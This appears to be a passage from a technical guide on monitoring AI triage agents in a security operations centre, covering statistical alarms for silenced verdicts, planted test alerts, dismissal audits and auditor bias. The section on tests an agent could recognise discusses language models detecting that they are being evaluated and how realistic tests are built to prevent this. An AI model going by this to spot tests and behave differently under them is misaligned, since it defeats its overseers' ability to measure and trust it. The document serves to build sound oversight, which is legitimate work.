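Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an average run length can hide many early false alarms because it is only a mean. A monitor that raised a false alarm on its first day half of the time, and otherwise on day 999, would have an average run length of 500 days. Some monitors are deliberately more sensitive at the start. One of Ramdas's examples has an average run length of 100 observations and a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first. If the data have already shifted by one standard deviation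 when monitoring begins, it detects the shift at the first observation 39% of the time. A monitor with only a 1% chance of a false alarm on the first observation could detect it then at most 9% of the time. The extra early sensitivity raises the worst-case delay for later changes from 10.8 to 11.5 observations. A SOC might accept the longer delay just after a model update, when a fault is most likely.

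### The gap rule

The simplest continuous monitor raises the alarm when the time since the last high-severity verdict exceeds *T*. To find its average run length, consider what can happen after each verdict restarts the clock. With probability e^(−λ*T*), no further verdict arrives within *T* days and the alarm goes off. It therefore takes e^(λ*T*) attempts on average to reach an alarm. Each attempt ends at the next verdict or after *T* days, whichever comes first, which takes (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ days on average. Multiplying the two gives

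average run length = (e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ

In the running example, λ is 2 a day. A gap of 3.45 days, which corresponds to a limit of 0.1% in the zero test, gives an average run length of about 500 days. A SOC that tested separate, consecutive windows of 3.45 days would have a false alarm only about every 3,450 days. Watching continuously makes false alarms about seven times as frequent, but it also catches silences that separate windows could miss by splitting them in two. If the SOC watches 20 such streams, it should expect a false alarm about every 25 days.

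If the agent stops giving high-severity verdicts completely, the alarm comes 3.45 days after the last one. That is about three days after the fault on average, because the clock has been running for an average of half a day when the fault occurs. For a partial loss, the same formula gives the mean delay, with the reduced rate in place of λ. If the rate falls from 2 to 0.6 a day, the mean delay is (e^(0.6 × 3.45) − 1)/0.6, or about 11.6 days. The rule is slow here because a single high-severity verdict restarts the clock, however few came before it.

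The SOC can also measure the gap between verdicts by the number expected in that time, instead of by days. This number grows more slowly at weekends or while a feed is down, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 6.9 without an actual verdict. Ramdas proves a general version of this method, in which the false-alarm guarantee applies per unit of exposure rather than per day. The SOC could then promise, for example, at most one false alarm per 250,000 alerts on average.

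### CUSUM

A CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") keeps the evidence from earlier days when an isolated verdict arrives. It needs two rates, the normal rate λ₀ and a reduced rate λ₁ that the SOC wants to detect. Each day, it compares how probable the day's count *X* is under the two rates. The logarithm of the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is the day's score:

score = (λ₀ − λ₁) − *X* × ln(λ₀/λ₁)

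The monitor adds each score to a running sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. A healthy agent's score is negative on average, so without the reset, a year of normal operation would bring the sum so far below zero that a new fault would take months to bring it back up.

With λ₀ = 2 and λ₁ = 0.6, the score is 1.4 − 1.204*X*. A day with no verdicts adds 1.4, a day with one adds 0.196, and a day with two subtracts about 1. The table shows an invented week, starting from zero, with a threshold of ln 500, or 6.21.

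| Day | High-severity verdicts | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | −2.21 | 0 (reset) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 1 | 0.20 | 3.19 |
| Saturday | 0 | 1.40 | 4.59 |
| Sunday | 0 | 1.40 | 5.99 |

By Sunday evening the sum is just below the threshold, and another day without a high-severity verdict would trigger the alarm. If Friday's verdict came late in the day, the gap rule would still be far from an alarm, because only two days have passed since then. But the agent has given only two high-severity verdicts since Tuesday morning, instead of the expected 12.

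Page (1954) introduced the method for factory inspection. Lorden showed that it is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides (1986) proved that it is exactly optimal, meaning that if both rates are known, no other monitor with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case mean delay. Lorden's work also shows that a threshold of *h* guarantees an average run length of at least e^*h*, so a threshold of ln 500 gives at least 500 days.

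If the alert rate falls to 0.6 a day, the sum rises by an average of 1.4 − 0.6 × 1.204 = 0.68 a day, so it reaches 6.21 in roughly 9 days. Under total silence, it rises by 1.4 a day and crosses the threshold on the fifth day. The table compares the two rules for other rates. Except for total silence, the CUSUM figures are approximations, so a SOC should simulate its own stream before relying on them.

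| High-severity verdicts per day | Mean days to alarm, gap rule | Mean days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 9 |
| 1 | 31 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 118 | 140 |
| 2 (normal) | 500 | 2,200 |

The last row shows how conservative the bound is. This CUSUM would run for about 2,200 days between false alarms, so the comparison with the gap rule understates how quickly a CUSUM can detect a drop. Lowering the threshold to about 4.7 would cut its average run length to roughly 500 days. It would then detect the fall to 0.6 a day in about 7 days and total silence in 4.

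The choice of λ₁ matters when the real loss is smaller than the one planned for. In this example the score is positive on average only if the rate falls below 1.16 a day. After a fall to 1.5, the sum still drifts downwards, and the alarm is triggered only by a chance run of quiet days. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that analyses of badly tuned CUSUMs mostly leave this case out, because they assume that the sum rises after the change. It also questions the proof of a published claim that the delay is then infinite. The delay here is finite, because five silent days in a row always trigger the alarm, but it is over four months. A SOC that wants to detect the loss of a quarter of its high-severity verdicts should set λ₁ closer to 1.5 and accept slower detection of larger losses.

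A CUSUM can be set up from a record of normal operation and a decision about what change to look for, without examples of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) monitors individual agents this way, using CUSUM alarms trained only on healthy runs. An alarm in the middle of a task returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint before it delivers an answer. The same method works on daily alert counts when the expected count varies from day to day. If the expected count for a day is μ and the SOC looks for a fall to 30% of it, the day's score is 0.7μ − 1.204*X*, where *X* is the observed count. If the endpoint feed is down and μ is only 0.2, a day with no high-severity alerts adds 0.14, instead of the 1.4 it would add if μ were 2.

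### Why two-sided charts are slow to detect a fall

Many monitoring products offer a general anomaly alarm for counts that are too high or too low. When counts are small, such an alarm can miss nearly all decreases. If a daily count averages 2, its standard deviation is 1.4, so a conventional lower limit of three standard deviations below the mean would be −2.2, and a count can't fall below zero.

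Smoothing the counts helps only partly. In *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, Weiß (2023) simulated a chart that tracks a moving average of Poisson counts with a mean of 2, giving each new count a weight of 10%. The chart raises an alarm when the moving average is more than 0.877 above or below 2. While the mean stayed at 2, a false alarm took 369 periods on average. An alarm took an average of 106 periods when the mean rose to 2.25 and 253 when it fell to 1.75. The main reason for the difference is that Poisson counts vary less when their mean is lower, so the moving average fluctuates less and takes longer to reach the lower limit.

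Another of Weiß's designs, meant to detect changes in the shape of the distribution as well, took an average of 454 periods to raise an alarm after the same fall. Its average run length without a fall is 370 periods, so this chart would be less likely to raise an alarm after the fall than before it. Weiß used symmetric limits for simplicity and notes that asymmetric ones can correct the imbalance. For a silent agent, it's easier to use a one-sided monitor, such as the gap rule or the CUSUM above, and a separate monitor for increases.

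### Betting against "no change"

The calculations for the gap rule and the CUSUM assume Poisson counts. *E-detectors* give a guarantee under weaker conditions and can be understood as a betting game. Each morning, the monitor stakes one new unit of play money on the claim that the agent has changed. It then multiplies all the money in the game by a factor *L*, which depends on that day's count. The only requirement is that *L* average at most 1 while the agent is healthy, so that betting against a healthy agent has no expected profit.

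For the running example, *L* can be e raised to the CUSUM score, which equals e^1.4 × 0.3^*X*. A day with no verdicts multiplies the money by 4.06, a day with one by 1.22, and a day with two by 0.36. Under the normal rate, *L* averages exactly 1.

The alarm goes off when the total wealth *M* reaches 1/α. Shin and colleagues prove the guarantee in one line. By the day *N* of the alarm, the monitor has staked *N* units in a game without expected profit, so its expected wealth is at most the expected value of *N*. But its wealth on that day is at least 1/α. Therefore

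1/α ≤ E[*M* at the alarm] ≤ E[*N*]

and the average run length is at least 1/α. A threshold of 500 gives at least 500 days. The guarantee also limits early false alarms, because the probability of one within the first *t* days is at most *t*/500. In the first 30 days, that is at most 6%. Ramdas shows that this property goes together with e-detectors. Any alarm rule that limits false alarms in this way, even when the monitoring period depends on the data, is equivalent to some e-detector.

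There are two common ways to count the money. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* version counts all of it, so the wealth follows *M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1) × *L*ₜ. The other version counts only the money from the most successful daily stake, so *M*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ₋₁, 1) × *L*ₜ, and the logarithm of this wealth is the CUSUM. The CUSUM bound is conservative because it leaves out the money from all the other stakes.

In the invented week, the total wealth at the end of each day is 0.1, 1.3, 9.5, 43, 53, 220 and 895. The Shiryaev–Roberts version therefore raises the alarm on Sunday, when the largest single stake is still worth 400. Its average run length is about 860 days, closer to the guaranteed 500 than the CUSUM's 2,200. Shin and colleagues recommend this version if a SOC's normal operation is too irregular for it to simulate the right threshold. With the same threshold, the Shiryaev–Roberts version never raises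 the alarm later than the CUSUM.

A SOC rarely knows how far an agent's rate will fall, but it can divide each day's stake between several bets, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes such mixtures as the standard way to handle an unknown change. Suppose half of each stake goes on a fall to 0.6 a day and half on a complete stop. The second bet multiplies its money by 7.39 on a silent day and loses everything if a single verdict arrives, much like the gap rule. Together, the bets detect total silence on the fourth day instead of the fifth, but they take about a day longer to detect a fall to 0.6 because each has only half of the money.

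A SOC can also calculate the factor without a Poisson model, by dividing 0.3^*X* by the average of 0.3^*X* over its normal days. If the variance of the daily counts is three times their mean, a negative binomial model puts that average at 1/2.4, so a silent day multiplies the money by 2.4. Total silence then takes seven days to detect. With the Poisson factor, the same clustered counts would produce an average profit of 69% a day from a healthy agent, and the guarantee would not hold.

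### Monitors that learn what to watch

In the methods so far, the SOC decides in advance what to count. But a new model might start to justify its closures in an unusual way while its severity counts stay the same, and nobody can list all such changes beforehand. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends e-detectors to this problem. Its monitor takes text or images as input and continually updates its estimate of what has changed.

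At each step, the monitor uses earlier observations to choose a scoring function *f* that should give high scores after the suspected change and low ones before it. It then scores the new observation and compares the result with the average score of a calibration set, a sample of *m* observations from normal operation. In the experiments, the wealth grew by the factor

1 + 0.5 × (*f*(new observation) − average of *f* over the calibration set)

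The monitor may choose *f* in any way that doesn't depend on the new observation or the calibration set. One monitor trains a classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere, and then bets on the answers.

Because the calibration average is only an estimate, the bets are only approximately fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations with sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations, it exceeded the target in every case except when a set of 10 was paired with the most demanding target, a run length of 10,000 observations. The team therefore used sets of 30.

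They tested the method on three sources of real data. In restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, they raised the share with yellow bills from 17% to 64% and, separately, the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The third source was clinical notes an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists in the 60 days before and after the supplier updated the model. In all three, the monitors that learned what to watch generally detected the change faster than those with a fixed measure. In the reviews, even a fixed monitor set to look for atmosphere was slow, because the text describing the change matched it poorly in the embedding space.

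The questions were fastest for the reviews, where only one thing had changed. The embeddings did better for the clinical notes, where the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions were still useful there because they showed what had changed, such as doctors having less unnecessary material to remove. The hospital's AI team also found the question-based monitor easier to act on. A typical stream of clinical notes cost about $14 in language-model fees.

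A triage agent's written rationales resemble these notes, so the method looks promising for a SOC. But high-severity verdicts are so rare that a calibration set of 30 alerts would contain one only about 11% of the time. The calibration unit would have to be a day instead of an alert, and an estimate of the normal rate from 30 days would typically be wrong by about 13%. Overestimating the rate by that much would cut the average run length of the CUSUM above by well over half. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the false-alarm guarantee fails if the monitor's own language model changes over time, which could happen if a supplier silently updates it. If the monitor and the triage agent use the same supplier, one update could change both.

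### Which guarantees survive dependence

Successive outputs of an AI agent are rarely independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that each interaction with a deployed model can influence the next, because users adapt, tools feed results back and sources change. The paper is a discussion without experiments, but the point applies directly to a SOC, where one attack campaign can produce alerts for days and an analyst's note can affect every later verdict. Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the next output *given the past*, rather than in its overall distribution.

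Dependence between verdicts makes the gap rule raise false alarms much more often. If the 2 verdicts a day come in about 1.1 independent clusters, as they do when the variance is three times the mean, the rule's average run length falls from 500 days to 40. The SOC would have to extend the gap to 5.7 days to restore it to 500. Weiß found a similar problem with the two-sided chart, whose average run length fell from 369 periods to between 90 and 95 when the variance was only two-thirds larger than the mean.

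E-detectors don't need independent observations, but the daily factor must average at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. An average of 1 over the whole year isn't enough. Suppose quiet days tend to follow quiet days, so that a healthy agent with a long-run average of two high-severity verdicts a day averages only one after a silent day. The Poisson factor then averages e^0.7, or about 2, just after a silent day has already raised the detector's value, so false alarms will come sooner than the guarantee allows. The CUSUM has the same problem because it uses the same factor.

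The guarantee holds again if each day's bet uses the expected count for that day, given the past. The SOC can estimate this from recent alert volumes and source severity, but not from the agent's own recent verdicts alone. If the estimate is uncertain, the SOC can use a deliberately low one. Suppose it's confident that a healthy agent's expected count never falls below 1.2 a day, and that each day's count follows a Poisson distribution around that day's expectation. A factor based on 1.2 then keeps the guarantee however the days depend on one another, but total silence takes seven days to detect instead of five.

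Zhou and colleagues assume independent observations in their proof. They built every stream in their experiments, including the streams of clinical notes, by drawing at random from a pool, so the experiments can't show how much this assumption matters. In a SOC, one attack could produce 20 nearly identical rationales in an hour, which the monitor might wrongly flag as a lasting change. Using only one rationale per incident would reduce this risk but wouldn't remove slower forms of dependence.

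### A false-alarm budget for many streams

To cut false alarms across 20 streams from one every 25 days to one every 500 days, a SOC needs an average run length of 10,000 days for each stream. Under the gap rule, it then waits 4.95 days instead of 3.45. The extra wait is short because the average run length grows exponentially with the gap.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study this problem for e-detectors. They point out that if no stream has changed, the first alarm must be false, and raising the threshold only delays it. No monitor with a finite average run length can therefore guarantee that, say, 95% of its alarms are real. They instead limit errors relative to the expected monitoring time.

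In the simpler of the two procedures, each of *K* streams has its own e-detector with a threshold of *K*/β, and the expected number of false alarms is at most β times the expected monitoring time. For 20 streams and a limit of one false alarm per 500 days, the threshold is 20 × 500, or 10,000. A single silent agent then triggers the alarm after seven days instead of five.

The second procedure lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence of a change at the same time. If *r* streams have enough evidence, the threshold for each is *K*/(α*r*). Suppose a faulty model update silences 10 of the 20 agents. With α = 1/500, the threshold for these 10 falls from 10,000 to 1,000, and all of them trigger the alarm on the fifth day. This procedure limits the expected share of reported streams that are false alarms, rather than the number of false alarms, again relative to the monitoring time.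 In simulations with 100 independent streams, it found more real changes than a time-adjusted CUSUM procedure and reported them sooner.

Neither procedure requires the streams to be independent of one another, which matters because agents in one organisation often share a model and a log database. But each bet must still be fair given the history of *all* the streams. If a quiet day at one branch makes a quiet day at another more likely, the second branch's expected count must reflect that.

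Identifying which streams have changed takes more evidence than detecting that something has changed somewhere. If the SOC mainly fears a fault that affects every agent, it can also watch the pooled count, using part of the budget. Giving the pooled count half the budget would double the thresholds for the individual streams and delay their alarms by about half a day under total silence.

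## Confirming with planted test alerts and audits of closed alerts

Counting verdicts can show that high-severity ones have become implausibly rare, but not whether the agent is at fault. To find out, the SOC needs alerts whose correct verdict it knows. It can insert artificial alerts, or have people work out the correct verdict for a sample of the alerts the agent closed.

### How to plant a test alert

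A *planted test alert* is an artificial alert with a known correct verdict, which the SOC inserts to see whether the agent reports it. The idea is older than triage agents. *Are Your Hunting Rules Still Working?* (Mertens, 2018) compares it to the fire-alarm tests that Belgian buildings hold at noon on the first Thursday of the month. A SOC that watches for suspicious domain lookups could look up a prearranged domain once a month, and if no alert follows, something is broken. One of Mertens's readers got such tests without extra work by not filtering out the company's own vulnerability scanner, so every scan set off the intrusion detectors.

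What a test covers depends on where it enters the pipeline.

| Entry point | Example | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Real action on a test machine | A lookup of the prearranged domain | Logging, parser, rules, deduplication, agent |
| Artificial event in the log stream | A simulated program launch | Rules, deduplication, agent (and the parser, if the event is a raw log line) |
| Finished alert in the agent's queue | A copy of an old phishing alert with new names and times | The agent and its tools |

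A test that enters the alert pipeline early covers more of it, but a failure is harder to trace, so it helps to also place a test alert directly in the agent's queue. If the agent reports that alert but a matching action on a test machine produces no report, the fault lies before the agent. If both tests fail, the agent or its tools are the likely cause.

Commercial simulation tools may not test the agent. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a feature that sends artificial events, labeled "SIMULATION", through the live log pipeline to check whether the detection rules fire. The platform keeps the resulting detections out of cases, automated playbooks and triage dashboards. That is sensible for testing rules, but a triage agent that works from those cases would never receive the simulated detections.

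An alert placed directly in the queue has a different weakness. If the SOC inserts only the alert, the agent will find no related activity when it searches the logs. Agents often dismiss alerts in that situation, so an agent that works properly might fail only because the test was incomplete. The SOC should also insert the logins, program launches and connections that a real attack would have left behind. The easiest way is to copy a past incident with all its records, shift the times and replace the names of people and machines.

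### Keeping tests out of the counts and the response

The software that counts verdicts and responds to attacks must be able to identify test alerts, but the agent must not. A label inside the alert would reveal the test to the agent. The SOC can instead keep a register of test alerts that the agent can't read, and compare each verdict with it after the agent has decided. Anyone who adapts Google's simulated events would also have to hide their label from the agent's searches. Omitting the label would make the events look like a real attack, and Google Cloud warns that its programming interface doesn't add it automatically.

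If test alerts stay in the count, they can hide an absence of real high-severity verdicts. Suppose the SOC plants 12 tests a day and a healthy agent reports 95% of them. This adds 11.4 high-severity verdicts a day to the 2 real ones. An agent that still reported the tests but closed the alerts for every real attack would give about 11 a day, so the zero test would never raise an alarm. The SOC should subtract the tests from both this count and the number of alerts handled, which the binomial formula uses.

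If the system responds to alerts automatically, a successful test might disconnect a server or lock an employee's account. Checking each verdict against the register before acting on it can prevent this, and using spare machines and test accounts limits the damage if the check fails. People can also interfere with the tests. In a product like Mobius, someone tired of a recurring test might mark its pattern as known behaviour, so that it never reaches the model.

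### How quickly tests reveal a failure

If a healthy agent reports 95% of the planted alerts, it misses any given one with probability 0.05. If the misses are independent, it misses two particular tests in a row with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. Three days without a high-severity verdict have the same probability under the Poisson formula, but two tests can be run within a few hours.

The SOC will run many tests, so it should also work out how often a healthy agent will miss several in a row by chance. If the agent misses each test with probability *q*, the mean number of tests until it has missed two in a row is (1 + *q*)/*q*². For three in a row, it is (1 + *q* + *q*²)/*q*³. With *q* = 0.05, these means are 420 and 8,420 tests.

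| Planted alerts per day | Misses in a row for an alarm | Delay after total failure | Mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 to 12 hours | 105 days |
| 4 | 3 | 12 to 18 hours | 2,105 days |
| 12 | 2 | 2 to 4 hours | 35 days |
| 12 | 3 | 4 to 6 hours | 702 days |

The last rule gives fewer false alarms than the gap rule of the previous section, which took about three days to detect total failure. Its advantage in speed is even greater for partial losses. An agent that misses half of the tests will miss three in a row after 14 tests on average, which takes 28 hours at 12 tests a day. The gap rule needed a month to detect the loss of half of the agent's real high-severity verdicts.

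The 95% detection rate is an assumption, plausible for a good agent, and each SOC has to measure its own. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, one agent detected 97.1% of the real attacks, with rates from 94.0% for misconfigurations to 99.3% for password guessing. But the best of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH missed 40% of attack alerts. An agent like that would miss two tests in a row 16% of the time, and it would take seven misses in a row to bring the probability below 0.0025. At 12 tests a day, the alarm would still come within 14 hours of a total failure.

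Using the same test alert every time would undermine the calculation, because an agent that misses it once will probably miss it again. The SOC needs varied test alerts, mostly ones that its own agent has reported before. How hard an alert is to catch also depends on the agent. Tsegai and colleagues found that AIDA, their redesigned agent, escalated 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five older designs had missed. The SOC should therefore measure the normal success rate again after changing models, with the same caution as when it resets a baseline.

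If the agent reports even one planted test alert, the system hasn't failed completely from the point where that alert entered, but it may still have failed partially. For example, an agent that can no longer search the email logs may still report every planted attack on a laptop.

### Tests that the agent could recognise

Planted alerts test the agent only on attacks that resemble them, and a SOC can't copy an attack it has never seen. They are also informative only if the agent treats them like real alerts. In other fields, people have treated test cases differently from real ones.

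At many airports, software projects pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags to test whether security officers notice them. Under EU rules, officers at many airports have to retrain if they score too low. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 such images from an airport where officers found 88% of the projected threats. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% contained visible errors or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying where nobody would hide one. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into packed bags. If officers recognise some of the images as fake, the 88% overstates how many real weapons they would find. An attack copied onto a test machine that nobody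 otherwise uses could look just as artificial.

*Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and that this may inflate their accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore submits mock cases disguised as real casework (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Because they go through the ordinary submission process, the mock cases test the whole laboratory and not only the examiner.

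Language models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models behave differently because of it.

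Realistic material makes tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted tests, real traffic and simulated traffic on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using three measures of whether the model notices that it is being tested. Handcrafted tests scored substantially higher than real traffic, while simulated traffic stayed within 2.6 times the real-traffic score on all three measures. This supports building planted alerts from past incidents instead of writing them from scratch. A SOC can check its own tests by showing another model pairs of alerts, one real and one planted, and asking which is planted. If the model is right much more than half the time, the triage agent might be able to tell them apart too.

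### Auditing the alerts that the agent closed

In a *dismissal audit*, people review a random sample of the alerts that the agent closed. Because the audit uses real alerts, it can find mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but it requires many reviews.

Suppose the agent in the running example has failed and closes all 500 alerts a day, including the 2 serious ones. Then 0.4% of its dismissals are wrong, and a random sample of 100 contains at least one serious alert with probability 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%. (If all 100 come from the same day, the probability is 36%, because the reviewer never draws the same alert twice.) By the rule of three, the SOC has to review about 750 alerts to raise the probability to 95%. At ten minutes each, that is 125 hours of work. At 100 reviews a day, it takes about a week, and the zero test would have raised the alarm days earlier.

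An audit is therefore a slow way to detect a sudden failure. It is more useful for finding weaknesses the agent has always had, which don't show up in alert counts. But even if 750 reviews find no mistake, the agent could still be wrongly closing almost two serious alerts a day.

Existing audits are mostly smaller. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel checked its human analysts' work. Expel used ISO 2859-1, a factory inspection standard that bases the sample size on the batch size and limits the number of defects. It reviewed 20 of about 500 alerts a day and tolerated up to four defects. If 2 of the 500 decisions were missed attacks, the sample would have an 8% chance of including at least one of them, and the day would pass inspection either way. This scheme works for common defects, such as incomplete investigations, but not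 for rare and serious ones.

Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, applies the same standard to AI analyses at the Swiss security provider InfoGuard, but sets different limits depending on how serious a defect is. The tolerated share is very small for the top class, which includes missed severe incidents, and larger for procedural errors. Repeated failures lead to larger samples and stricter limits, and consistently good results lead to smaller samples. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that the security company Intezer reviews a random 5% of all alerts its system processes. In the running example that would be 25 alerts a day, so reaching 750 would take a month. Both companies are describing their own services, and neither reports how many missed attacks its reviews have found.

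### Sampling where mistakes are more likely

A SOC can find more mistakes with the same effort if it knows which alerts are more likely to contain one. InfoGuard groups its cases by sensor type and criticality and gives each group its own review quota, so critical cases are reviewed much more often.

Suppose that 40 of the 500 daily dismissals have a high source severity and contain, on average, 1.5 of the 2 wrong dismissals, leaving 0.5 among the other 460. Reviewing all 40, plus a random 60 of the rest, still takes 100 reviews a day. But the expected number of wrong dismissals among those reviewed rises from 0.4 to about 1.57, and the probability of finding at least one on a given day rises from 33% to 79%. If the SOC reviewed only the group with high source severity, it would need about 80 reviews instead of 750 for a 95% chance of finding a wrong dismissal.

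The audit should still include some of the less severe alerts, because otherwise it could never discover an attack that the detection tools had rated as minor. The mixed sample loses little if the guess about severity is wrong. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, it finds as many as a simple random sample would. Even if all the mistakes are among the 460 less severe alerts, the daily chance of finding one only falls to about 23%.

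Estimating the total number of mistakes requires weighting the results. The SOC reviewed 60 of the 460 alerts, so each mistake found there represents about 7.7. If the auditors find two mistakes among the 40 and one among the 60, the estimate for the day is 9.7, but it is very uncertain because the sample is so small.

Grouping by alert type works the same way. For an audit, the groups can even depend on the agent's behaviour, such as whether its searches found any records, as long as the SOC gives every dismissal a known, nonzero chance of selection.

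### Combining human and machine labels

Another way to reduce the work is to let a second model review many dismissals and use people to correct for its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this into a continuous monitor. At each step, people label a few outputs as right or wrong, and the second model labels those same outputs and many more. The monitor then estimates the error rate as

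estimate = *H* + η × (*M*_rest − *M*_same)

*H* is the error rate according to the human labels, *M*_same is the error rate according to the second model's labels on the same outputs, and *M*_rest is the error rate according to its labels on the outputs that only it has labelled. The weight η sets how much the machine labels count.

For example, suppose auditors review 100 dismissals and find 4% wrong. The second model flags 10% of the same 100 and 9% of another 1,500. With η = 1, the estimate is 4% + 9% − 10%, or 3%. The second model flags far too many dismissals in both groups, so the excess cancels out on average. However bad the second model is, the estimate is right on average if both groups are random samples of the same dismissals and the auditors are right. A good second model makes the estimate more precise because its labels correlate with the true errors.

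The monitor averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and calculates a lower bound on the true average. It raises the alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error rate plus a user-chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, which was a generous 25% in most of the experiments.

One experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered multiple-choice and similar questions from five public collections. At each step the monitor received one correct label and 15 machine labels. The researchers introduced harder questions from step 200, and the model's average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the correct labels raised the alarm at about step 530, and one that used both kinds of label raised it at about step 500. Adding the machine labels therefore cut the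 delay in detection from about 250 steps to about 220, or by 12%.

The improvement depended on the labelling model. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, which shortened the delay by about a third. These results used a weight η that the monitor adjusted according to how well past machine labels had matched the correct ones. With a fixed weight of 1, the weakest model barely helped, bringing the alarm forward only to step 528.

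Machine labels can even delay the alarm. The correction allows the estimate to fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Zhang and colleagues show that this wider range loosens the bound. The second model has to be accurate enough to make up for the loss. In a SOC, it also shouldn't miss the same attacks as the agent. If it does, the estimate is still right on average, but only because the human labels account for those attacks.

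The method works poorly for very rare mistakes. If 0.4% of dismissals are wrong, a person who labels one dismissal per step will see a wrong one about every 250 steps. The method would work better on dismissals of alerts with high source severity, almost 4% of which are wrong in the example, or on common defects such as unsupported claims in the agent's rationale.

Averaging from the start also makes the monitor slow to detect late changes. Suppose the agent's error rate is 2% for 300 days and then rises to 10%, with a tolerance of 4 percentage points. Even if the SOC knew every error exactly, the average would take another 300 days to cross the limit. The SOC should restart the monitor regularly, although every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

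### Why auditors should not see the verdict

These calculations assume that the auditors recognise wrong dismissals. They are less likely to do so if they know what the agent decided. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this effect in a trial of Microsoft's own product. Antipov reports, without naming a study, that analysts told "safe" missed three times as many attacks, and Bono's trial may be the source of that claim.

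The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails that the agent called malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got this order without the verdicts. The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created an error by giving one malicious email in each queue a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible justification taken from a harmless email.

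Of the analysts who saw that verdict, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Correct verdicts helped analysts clear harmless emails, raising the share cleared from 65% in the control group to 86%. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect.

The result is based on one email per analyst, with roughly 26 misses against 9. Part of the difference could come from the order of the queue, because one group always saw the emails with "not malicious" verdicts last, while the other saw them in random positions. The analysts had also read that such verdicts were 95% correct, which gave them good reason to trust the verdicts. Still, the difference is large, and an auditor in a SOC would have much the same reason to trust the agent.

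An audit should hide the agent's verdict from the auditors, because the control group, which did not see it, caught 83% of the kind of email that the agent had wrongly cleared. In the running example, auditors with that success rate would need about 900 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding a wrong dismissal, while auditors who saw the verdict and caught only 54% would need about 1,400. Bono concludes that there is little point in having analysts review what the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. That may be true of routine work, where time is short.

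Other evidence suggests that the influence varies with the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the AI's side, and in 38 of those their first estimate had been on the correct side. These 38 cases are 7% of the total, which understates the effect of bad advice because the total includes cases where the advice was good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An audit form that lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written explanation for disagreement would have the same effect.

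*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a working SOC and found seven cases in which analysts reversed the assistant's draft verdict. In all seven, the assistant had labeled the case "malicious" and the analyst closed it as benign. No analyst reversed a "benign" draft. Comparing drafts with final verdicts can't show whether the assistant never labeled a malicious case benign or analysts didn't notice when it did.

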